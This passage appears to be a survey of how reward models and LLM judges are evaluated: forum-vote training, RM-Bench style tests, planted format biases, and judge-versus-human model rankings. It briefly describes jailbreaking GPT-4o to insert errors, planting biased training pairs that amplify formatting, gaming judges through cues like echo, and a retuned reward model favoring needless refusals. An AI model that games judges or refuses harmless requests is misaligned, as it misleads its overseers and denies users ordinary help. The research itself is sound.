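The two results are closer than the conclusions suggest. If quality and score are related roughly like two correlated normal variables, the higher-scoring of two random articles is the better one 69% of the time at a rank correlation of 0.54, and 80% of the time at 0.80. The 68% from the game is just below that range, and the game's pairs were difficult because at least one image in each came from the top quarter of its community and many pairs had similar scores.

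The remaining difference may come from how quality is defined. Stoddard defines it as an article's appeal to the people who vote in that community and infers it from their votes, so any imitation the model misses counts as quality. This is a particular risk for the news and pictures communities, where Stoddard left out the displayed score because including it gave implausible position effects. The study also excluded articles that almost nobody saw. On Hacker News, only about 1,500 of 5,000 submissions reached the main ranking, so good articles that sank immediately don't count against the voting system.

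In the game, the better of two images is the one most players choose. That measure is independent of Reddit's votes, but the players were different people from the voters. Many came from a community about web games, and they judged the images months or years after the original votes. The players were also often divided. If 55% of all potential players prefer one image, a sample of 50 will fail to show a majority for it about a quarter of the time, so some of the apparent errors in Reddit's scores are probably errors in the game's majorities.

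A judge that always picked the image most players preferred would score only 68% against labels based on Reddit scores. Individual players' preferences matched those labels 54% of the time. These figures are for images, and people may agree more easily about which comments are helpful. Both studies measured whether people liked something, not whether it was true or useful.

### Reward models trained on forum votes

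*WorldPM* tests what a reward model can learn from a very large number of such votes. A team led by researchers at Alibaba first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They compared the results with ArmoRM, an existing open reward model.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Checkable questions | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
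| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The model trained on Reddit votes predicted arena votes only slightly better than chance, while the one trained on Stack Exchange votes predicted them better than ArmoRM did. Even a model trained only on votes on mathematics answers did better than ArmoRM. The votes evidently contain information about answers in general, despite the effects of timing and position.

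The team then trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. The two answers in each pair had different net votes, but the main description of the method doesn't mention a condition on posting times. Without such a condition, some labels will reflect the head start that earlier answers get, which the Stanford rule removes.

With more training data, models of every size got steadily better at rejecting answers that contained planted errors or were off-topic. On questions with checkable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, the 7-billion one improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve on any. But none of the models got better at predicting arena votes, the expert labels in HelpSteer2 or GPT-4's labels in *RMB*. On these tests, the loss soon leveled off or rose.

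The team attributes this partly to style. In the forum data, people tended to prefer longer answers, and early in training the models relied on length even more than people did. The models were right on 82% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. With more training, accuracy rose on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others, so the models' choices depended less on length. If arena voters and GPT-4 reward length and formatting, a model that stops relying on those features will score lower against their labels even as it improves in other ways.

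To check this, the team applied style control to the test results. The adjustment made a substantial difference on arena votes and GPT-4's labels, which grew with training, but little difference on the HelpSteer2 labels, which came from trained annotators. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the two human-labeled tests, but more training data still brought no improvement. Style therefore explains only part of the results, and the team suspects that the forum's preferences conflict with the test labels in other ways. Disagreement among the labelers also limits these scores, though that alone would not explain why the loss sometimes rose.

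Pretraining on forum votes was more useful when the team then trained the model on other preference data. They trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, with and without the pretraining, and adjusted the test scores for style. Pretraining raised accuracy from 70.5% to 78.8% on a programming test and from 69.9% to 77.2% on a mathematics test, but only from 64.8% to 66.7% on arena votes. When the team used about 800,000 pairs instead of 7,000, pretraining added less than one point on arena votes and almost nothing on the programming test, but still nearly four points in mathematics.

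## Tests that separate a judge's grasp of content from its taste in style

Preference labels can reflect length, formatting and tone as well as substance, so two judges can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in 300 of a benchmark's 400 pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 75%, the same as a judge that reads the answers and gets three quarters of the pairs right whether the better answer is longer or shorter.

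| Judge | Better answer is longer (300 pairs) | Better answer is shorter (100 pairs) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the content | 225 right | 75 right | 75% |
| Picks the longer answer | 300 right | 0 right | 75% |

When the better answer is shorter, the judges' accuracies are 75% and 0%. A length-only baseline would expose this shortcut, but other shortcuts are harder to foresee. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that in the original RewardBench's mathematics questions, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A judge could do well on such pairs without checking any mathematics. Several research teams have therefore built tests that vary style separately from content.

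### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, so a judge can't succeed by recognizing which answer came from a stronger model. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or software tests to find a correct one and an incorrect one. For safety, the correct response is to refuse a harmful request or to answer a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

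Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
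| **Correct: detailed, formatted** | easy | easy | normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are the averages over the cells with those names. A judge unaffected by style would score about the same on all three. A judge that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal by guessing, and 0% on hard.

One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a sentence correctly stating that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence incorrect but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect sentence raised its score to 4.66.

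Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the best overall score, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%. The paper's abstract presents this figure as the average for leading models under style interference. The top 20 models did average almost the same, 46.0%, and only seven of them exceeded 50%.

A hard accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that a judge ignores content. If correctness adds *c* to the log-odds of picking an answer and a more elaborate style adds *s*, the log-odds of a right choice are *c* + *s* on easy pairs, *c* on normal pairs and *c* − *s* on hard pairs. This gives a rough estimate of each influence:

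$$c \approx \operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{normal}}), \qquad s \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{easy}}) - \operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{hard}})\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Content *c* | Style *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% | 1.08 | 1.11 |
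| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% | 0.83 | 1.46 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% | 1.79 | 0.79 |

The best model of 2024 gave about as much weight to an elaborate style as to being right. The next two rows show real judges that resemble the two imaginary ones. Their averages are almost identical, but one strongly favors elaborate answers and the other slightly favors plain ones.

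The last row shows a newer model, with scores from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). The model's developers trained it on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. The model is much better at recognizing correct answers, and style affects it less, but its accuracy still drops by almost 16 points from normal to hard pairs. Recent papers may not show such a drop. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, reports RM-Bench accuracy averaged over the difficulty levels.

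Hard accuracy also depends on more than style. The short answers are summaries, and in chat the correct ones average 40 tokens, while the formatted incorrect ones average 489. Some users might reasonably prefer a long answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence. That preference is harder to justify in mathematics, where the result has to be right, but the best model of 2024 had a hard accuracy of only 28.4% there.

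### Changing one feature at a time

RM-Bench compares a judge with the correct answer, while *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares judges with people. GPT-4o exaggerated one feature of an answer (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness), then rewrote the result to remove that feature. People and judges both compared the two rewrites. Because both answers had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting weren't limited to one of them. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

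Four reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs on average. They disagreed on more than 50% of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on about 13% of those that tested lists. The reward models picked the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The models picked the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. Three LLM judges picked the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people were evenly split.

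Some of this disagreement comes from the human labelers. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two thirds, so coin flips would average 75%. Agreement on the flattering answers was 74.1%. People were also evenly split overall, so the majority's choice on those pairs may be close to random, and no judge could then match it reliably. Agreement on vague answers was 85.7%, so the reward models' failure there is stronger evidence against them, although the three labelers for that feature were members of the research team.

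To retrain the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took ordinary training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and rewrote the rejected answer to show the feature in exaggerated form. Retraining on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, plus some ordinary pairs for lists and jargon, reduced the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% confidence interval |
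|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. The reward models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did, so training them against those features may have made them agree less with people. Their RewardBench scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

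The altered answers can also be unnatural. In the paper's example of a lengthened answer, a plain statement that exercise reduces stress becomes "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress", and the new version adds advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day. People who rejected it may have disliked the clumsy wording more than the length.

### Planting a format bias

A judge can learn a strong preference from a small imbalance in its training data. In a sample of the data behind Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, labelers chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. *From Lists to Emojis* tested how little biased data is enough to create such a preference. The researchers removed all examples with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was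 the same answer without it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs per feature that differed only in formatting.

| Biased pairs added | Picks the answer with bold text | Picks the answer with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

This small amount of data is probably enough because the answers in each added pair differ only in formatting. The training loss on these pairs can fall only if the reward model scores formatted answers higher, and the rest of the data contains no formatted answers that would counteract this.

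The reward model was then used for best-of-*n* sampling. In its training data, 0.7% of pairs were biased toward bold text and 1.4% toward lists. As *n* increased from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect. The team started with a model that rarely used bold text and trained it using the same reward model, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO here trained the model on pairs of its own answers that the reward model ranked best and worst.

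| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds with new answers each time | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Repeated rounds make the bias worse because each round starts from a policy that already formats more of its answers. But the planted pairs may not account for the whole increase, because an earlier model trained with a similar multi-round recipe and a reward model without planted pairs used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. Single-round runs with different reward models are better evidence for the effect of the planted pairs. In those runs, adding examples with bold text led to more bold text.

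The team also trained a reward model with a separate output to absorb the effect of formatting, and ignored that output when scoring answers. On the formatting test, this corrected model preferred bold text 50.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model, and lists 53.0% of the time, compared with 92.5%. On the RewardBench pairs where both answers or neither had the formatting, the two models' accuracies were within 1.5 points on chat, difficult chat and safety, and the corrected model was 4.6 points better on reasoning. Two reward models can therefore have similar accuracy but differ greatly in how much they favor formatting.

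### Creative writing without errors to find

A judge that is good at finding errors may still be poor at choosing between two competent poems. To test this, Ying, Li and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench (*Beyond Correctness*, 2025), a set of 1,800 pairs of stories, speeches, advertisements and other texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, and trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. They kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

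Four conventional reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The paper contrasts this with scores of about 95% on RewardBench and concludes that reward models mainly learn to detect errors. The comparison can't isolate the effect of removing errors, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and labelers. The paper also reports no human accuracy on its pairs, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

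The texts are also poorly matched for length. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at about 962 and 792. A preference for length should therefore have helped a judge. RM-Mistral-7B, the best conventional reward model in English, scored 62.6%, far above chance for 1,200 pairs. Length may explain part of its lead, because a model of the same name had a hard accuracy of only 34.9% on RM-Bench. The 52.7% average is a little doubtful, because two of the four models have the same English average and identical English results in seven of the eight genres, probably through a copying error.

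The paper also emphasizes how much accuracy varies between genres. On Chinese poetry, one reward model scored 18.2% (2 of 11 choices correct) and another 81.8% (9 of 11). With so few choices, chance could account for much of the difference.

The three reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding did better, averaging 64.6% across both languages. The paper's headline figure for them, 81.8%, is the best model's English score. Reasoning didn't reliably help the LLM judges, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1% in English.

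### Where LLM judges depart from arena voters

Altered answers reveal how a judge responds to a particular change, but not how its choices differ from people's in ordinary use. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimated these differences for six LLM judges on 5,000 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Their model is

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta\, Z_{\text{voters}} + \gamma^{\top} x$$

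where each *Z* is the strength of preference for one answer over the other, and *x* holds the measured differences between the answers. A positive *γ* means that the judge values a feature more than voters do. The team started with 47 features and merged those that were closely correlated. Only three of the resulting features showed a statistically significant difference for any judge, and those three did so for all six.

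| Feature | *γ* for GPT-4.1 | Range across the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.25 to +0.77 |

By these estimates, LLM judges reward length less than voters do. Maia Polo and colleagues found this pattern even for GPT-4 Turbo, although AlpacaEval's length correction had suggested the opposite for that judge. They think the results differ because they compared individual answers, while the AlpacaEval study compared whole models.

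Random errors by the judges may be another reason. The equation treats a judge's preference as an exact combination of the voters' preference and the measured features. If a judge picked answers at random, its choices would not help predict the votes, but length would, so the judge would appear in the regression to greatly undervalue length. Ordinary judges also make some random errors, which could explain part of the negative estimates for length and creativity, since voters tend to like both.

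Such errors don't easily explain the positive estimate for bold text, because voters tend to like bold text too. The formatting experiments support this estimate. When *From Lists to Emojis* compared answers with and without bold text, GPT-4 Turbo favored the bold version 89.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

The differences may also depend on the subject. None was statistically significant on technical questions alone, though the smaller sample made differences harder to detect.

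### Tuning a judge to the test

Developers who know how a test works can raise a judge's score on it without improving the judge's grasp of content. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench to reduce a reward model's style bias. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would affect the model's loss on easy, normal and hard comparisons, then retrained the model with weights chosen to make it worse on easy comparisons and better on normal and hard ones.

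| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |

Hard accuracy rose by 14 points, while normal accuracy, where both answers have the same style, fell slightly. By the rough calculation used earlier, the influence of style fell from 1.13 to 0.38, and the influence of content fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The reweighting did what the team intended, but someone who saw only the hard score might have thought the model had become better at recognizing correct answers. The team had also used the benchmark to choose the weights, so it was no longer an independent check on this model. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when selecting their settings.

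The reweighting also had a side effect on comparisons that use harmless questions that sound alarming. In these, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which is often much shorter. The retrained model's accuracy on the easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, so it scored the needless refusal higher almost half the time.

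## Judging single answers and ranking whole models

Developers often use a judge to decide which of two models is better. They run both models on hundreds or thousands of prompts and count how often the judge prefers each one. Accuracy measures agreement on single pairs of answers, which is called pair-level agreement. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of whole models matches a reference ranking. A judge can be good at one and poor at the other, depending on whether its errors cancel out across prompts.

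### Random and one-sided errors

Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of 2,000 prompts, and model B on the other 40%. One judge is right 70% of the time, and its errors fall at random. A then wins 70% of the prompts where it was better and 30% of those where it was worse:

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

With 2,000 prompts the standard error is about 1.1 points, so 54% is a clear lead. A second judge is right 90% of the time, but all its errors favor B. It gives B the 800 prompts B should win and 200 that A should have won. Each model then wins 1,000 prompts, so the second judge ranks them as tied even though it is more accurate than the first.

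Random errors shrink a lead without reversing it. If A is truly better on a share *w* of prompts and the judge's accuracy is *a*, then

$$\text{A's share of wins} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

At 70% accuracy, A's margin over an even split shrinks from ten points to four. A developer needs roughly six times as many prompts as with a perfect judge to be equally sure of the winner, but with enough prompts, a judge with any accuracy above 50% can identify it. One-sided errors, however, shift the overall result by the same amount no matter how many prompts there are, so the second judge would still report a draw with 20,000 prompts.

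*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out the worst case for a judge that scores each model separately. If the judge agrees with the truth on a share *r* of answers, it can overrate or underrate a model by up to 1 − *r*. It might overrate one model and underrate another, so agreement guarantees the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 20 percentage points at 90% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing their order would take more than 99% agreement.

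Such bad luck is rare with real judges, but Dorner and colleagues also show a realistic failure. They used Llama-3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU. The key was 79% correct, yet it got the order of ten leading models badly wrong. Such a key marks a model wrong for correctly answering a question that the judge missed. If each question has two options and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, the ranking is exactly reversed, because each additional correct answer contradicts the key.

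Which pairs the judge gets wrong also matters. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all matched human choices on 60% of pairs. The more a judge's errors fell on pairs of very different quality, the worse its ranking. They then had small language models rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand. Gemma-3-4B picked the same text whichever was shown first for 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Gemma was least consistent on texts of similar difficulty, where a wrong or missing verdict does little damage to the ranking.

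### Rankings on questions with known answers

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether pairwise comparisons can rank models by correctness. They used five benchmarks with known answers and removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. An LLM judge, which was not shown the correct answer, compared two models' answers and chose the one it was more confident was right. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to these verdicts and compared the resulting ranking of 10 to 27 models with their ranking by benchmark accuracy.

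The table shows Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means 10% of pairs are in the wrong order.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o3 | phi-4 | gemma-3-27b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
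| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Remeli and Hardt's conference slides give the rank correlation as above 0.79. This holds for the averages of the three OpenAI judges, but not for every benchmark or for the other two judges. The ranked models differed widely in ability, from Qwen3 0.6B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes them easier to rank. Remeli and Hardt also dropped models whose accuracy was within one point of another model's. Restoring them on GSM8K raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

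In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't choose by correctness. Ranking the models from these pairs alone still gave a tau of 0.68, compared with about 0.8 for all pairs. The judge tended to prefer the more accurate model's answer even when that answer was no more correct than the other.

Part of the reason is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself or invents further questions. On BBH, they detected echo in none of GPT-4o's answers and in 98% of Qwen3-0.6B's. To test whether echo affects verdicts, they took 500 pairs in which neither answer had echo and both were right or both were wrong. The judge, o3, chose the first answer 65% of the time. Adding echo to the first answer reduced this to 29%, and adding it to the second raised it to 81%. On 108 pairs where exactly one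 answer was correct, echo had no clear effect.

Echo can't help a judge find a correct answer when both answers are wrong. It still improves the ranking of models because models that echo also tend to be less accurate, so a preference for answers without echo tends to favor the better model. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) describes the same benefit in mathematics, where all the large judges it tested consistently picked the more competent of two models. The benefit lasts only while the cue correlates with ability. A developer could train a weak model to stop after its answer, and it would win more comparisons without getting more questions right. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimized to win.

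Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings only slightly. Removing the effect of style from arena rankings also did not bring them closer to capability benchmarks.

On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b judged models that were much better than it at answering the questions. It answered only 4.9% correctly itself. When it graded answers one at a time as correct or incorrect, its grades put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order. Comparing answers in pairs reduced this to 20% according to the paper's main text, or 22% based on the tau in its appendix. A weak judge may be unable to answer a question but still able to detect which of two replies looks less reliable.

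Comparisons beat direct grading for three of the four weak judges on SimpleQA, though one of the three, phi-4, still put 42% of pairs in the wrong order (a tau of 0.16). The exception was gemma-3-27b, which marked 91% of attempted answers correct although even the best models were right only about half the time. That made it nearly useless for checking an individual answer, but its rare "incorrect" verdicts fell mostly on the weakest models, and its direct grades ranked the models fairly well, with a tau of 0.67.

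All five judges were language models and all the questions had right answers, so the results may not apply to human voters or to requests for advice or poetry. In marketing, for instance, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that rank correlations between LLM judges and human panels were typically 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often changed the models' ranking.

### Matching people's ranking of models

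*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested judges against a human ranking on a larger scale, with 48 judges. These were eight reward models and ten LLMs, each LLM prompted in four ways. Every judge scored the answers of 63 models to 500 difficult prompts, and the team compared the resulting ranking of the models with Chatbot Arena's. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with a five-step verbal scale, reached a tau of 0.83, and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82.

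Judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench were not always better at ranking models. The comparison is imperfect because Gera and colleagues prompted the LLMs somewhat differently from RewardBench, and some reward models may be overfitted to that benchmark. They also found two traits that a pair-level score doesn't show.

One trait is decisiveness, a judge's tendency to separate models by wider margins than arena voters do. Where voters preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. A consistent judge can produce wider gaps because voters sometimes choose carelessly and differ in taste. More decisive judges tended to rank models better (correlation 0.55).

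The other is bias toward particular models, which was correlated with worse rankings (−0.56). Most judges overrated Athene-70B and often put it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the arena, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Combining the judges' verdicts won't remove a bias they share.

The judges and the arena voters in *JuStRank* saw different answers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) avoided this by having five newer judges evaluate 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, involving nine models, that already had human votes. The last column of the table covers 23 pairs of models where voters preferred one model by at least 60–40, and counts those on which up to 100 of the judge's verdicts did not reliably reproduce the voters' choice.

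| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Model pairs in the wrong order, of 36 | Unresolved pairs, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |

All five kappas are low, partly because Han and Kim excluded tied votes, so a judge that declared a tie could never match the voter. Even so, Flash-Lite and Haiku ranked the models almost as the voters did. For 22 of the 23 pairs, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to rank the two models, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. These two judges disagreed with many individual voters, but their verdicts had less random variation than the voters' did.

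Collecting more verdicts didn't solve the problem for the other judges, as one would expect if their disagreements with voters were one-sided. Luna scored Anthropic's models 24.5 points higher than voters did, and Opus scored Alibaba's 19 points lower. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. The tau values alone can't establish that the disagreements were one-sided, because with only nine models, random errors at the same rates could have produced equally poor rankings.

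A judge can disagree with the voters without being wrong. Opus and Sonnet may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, though Han and Kim did not test this. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its performance.

When developers have no human votes, they sometimes check a judge's conclusion against that of a judge from another company. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on the winner in all 23 contests with a statistically clear human winner, but the voters disagreed with both judges on one. Requiring Luna to agree with either judge removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions, but left conclusions for only eight contests.

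### Choosing a model and scoring an answer

A judge can have a high rank correlation across many models and still often misorder two that perform similarly. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had a judge score conversations between 25 customer-service agents and simulated customers, then compared the scores with a largely automatic check of whether each agent had completed the task. The judge's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by success. (Spearman's measure usually gives higher values than Kendall's tau.) But when two agents' success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, the judge ranked the less successful one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for wider gaps.

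The 31% has a 95% interval from 12% to 50%, and some of these disagreements may come from noise in the measured success rates. Still, more than half of the pairs among the better agents were this close. A developer choosing between two versions of a good model faces the same kind of close comparison, so the judge's accuracy on widely separated models is poor evidence that it will pick the right version.

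A modest number of human labels on the actual contest can correct for one-sided errors. Dorner and colleagues analyze a method that adds the judge's average error on a labeled sample to its average verdict on the rest:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on unlabeled prompts} + \text{average of (human − judge) on labeled prompts}$$

In the example with models A and B, suppose reliable human labels are available for 200 of the 2,000 prompts. The second judge picks A on 50% of the unlabeled prompts, and the labels show that it underrates A by about ten points, so the corrected estimate is 60%. The standard error is about 2.4 points, and matching it without the judge would take roughly 400 human labels. The savings are limited for the newest models. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of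 labels needed by more than half.

Scoring individual answers is a different task, because each verdict is used on its own. In *GAUGE*, 20% of the conversations that the judge rated as satisfactory had failed. That is half the overall failure rate of 40%, but still too many for a developer who wants to catch every failure. Human impressions did not help identify failures, since 57.5% of the conversations that a panel of three people found satisfying had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample.

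System-level agreement can therefore justify using a judge to choose a model, provided the test included models as close together as the candidates. Filtering answers or labeling training pairs requires high pair-level accuracy on answers like the ones the judge will see. The judge that couldn't separate A from B is much better for picking the stronger answer to each of the 2,000 prompts, because it makes 200 mistakes and the other judge makes 600.

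## How well accuracy predicts the results of optimization

If accuracy measures skill at picking the better answer, a more accurate judge should give better results in best-of-n sampling and RLHF. To test this, researchers measure the accuracy of several judges, optimize the same policy with each one, and check whether the more accurate judges led to better answers. If they did, a developer can choose a judge by its benchmark score instead of paying for a training run with every candidate.

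### Correlations from 0.22 to 0.87

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran the test in a setting where the truth is known. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, each time swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a different share of the training pairs. One of the ten then served as the gold reward, the scoring function that an experiment treats as the truth, and the other nine as judges. Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward, which gave 90 combinations. For each, the team calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

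$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{judge}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here *J* is the average gold reward of a policy's answers, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are the ones optimized with the judge and with the gold reward. A value of 1 means the judge worked as well as the gold reward, 0 means optimizing with the judge left the average gold reward unchanged, and a negative value means it lowered the average.

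The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. A correlation of 0.75 seems stronger than that, but judges with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different results. The team also ranked the policies and averaged one divided by the rank of the most accurate judge's policy. This average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while picking one of the nine judges at random would give about 0.31.

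Other studies have made different choices at each step. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained policies with nine existing reward models and let visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the results. Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench 2 with the results of best-of-16 sampling for 113 judges and PPO for 17. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM judges that explain their verdicts. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can recognize what suits a particular user.

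| Study | Judges | Optimization | Measure of success | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | human votes | up to 0.80 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | best-of-n | gold reward | 0.75 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | nine benchmarks | 0.72 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | gold reward | 0.61 |
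| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | LLM judge with the user's criteria | 0.37 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | best-of-16 | LLM judge with the user's criteria | 0.26 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | reinforcement learning | eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |

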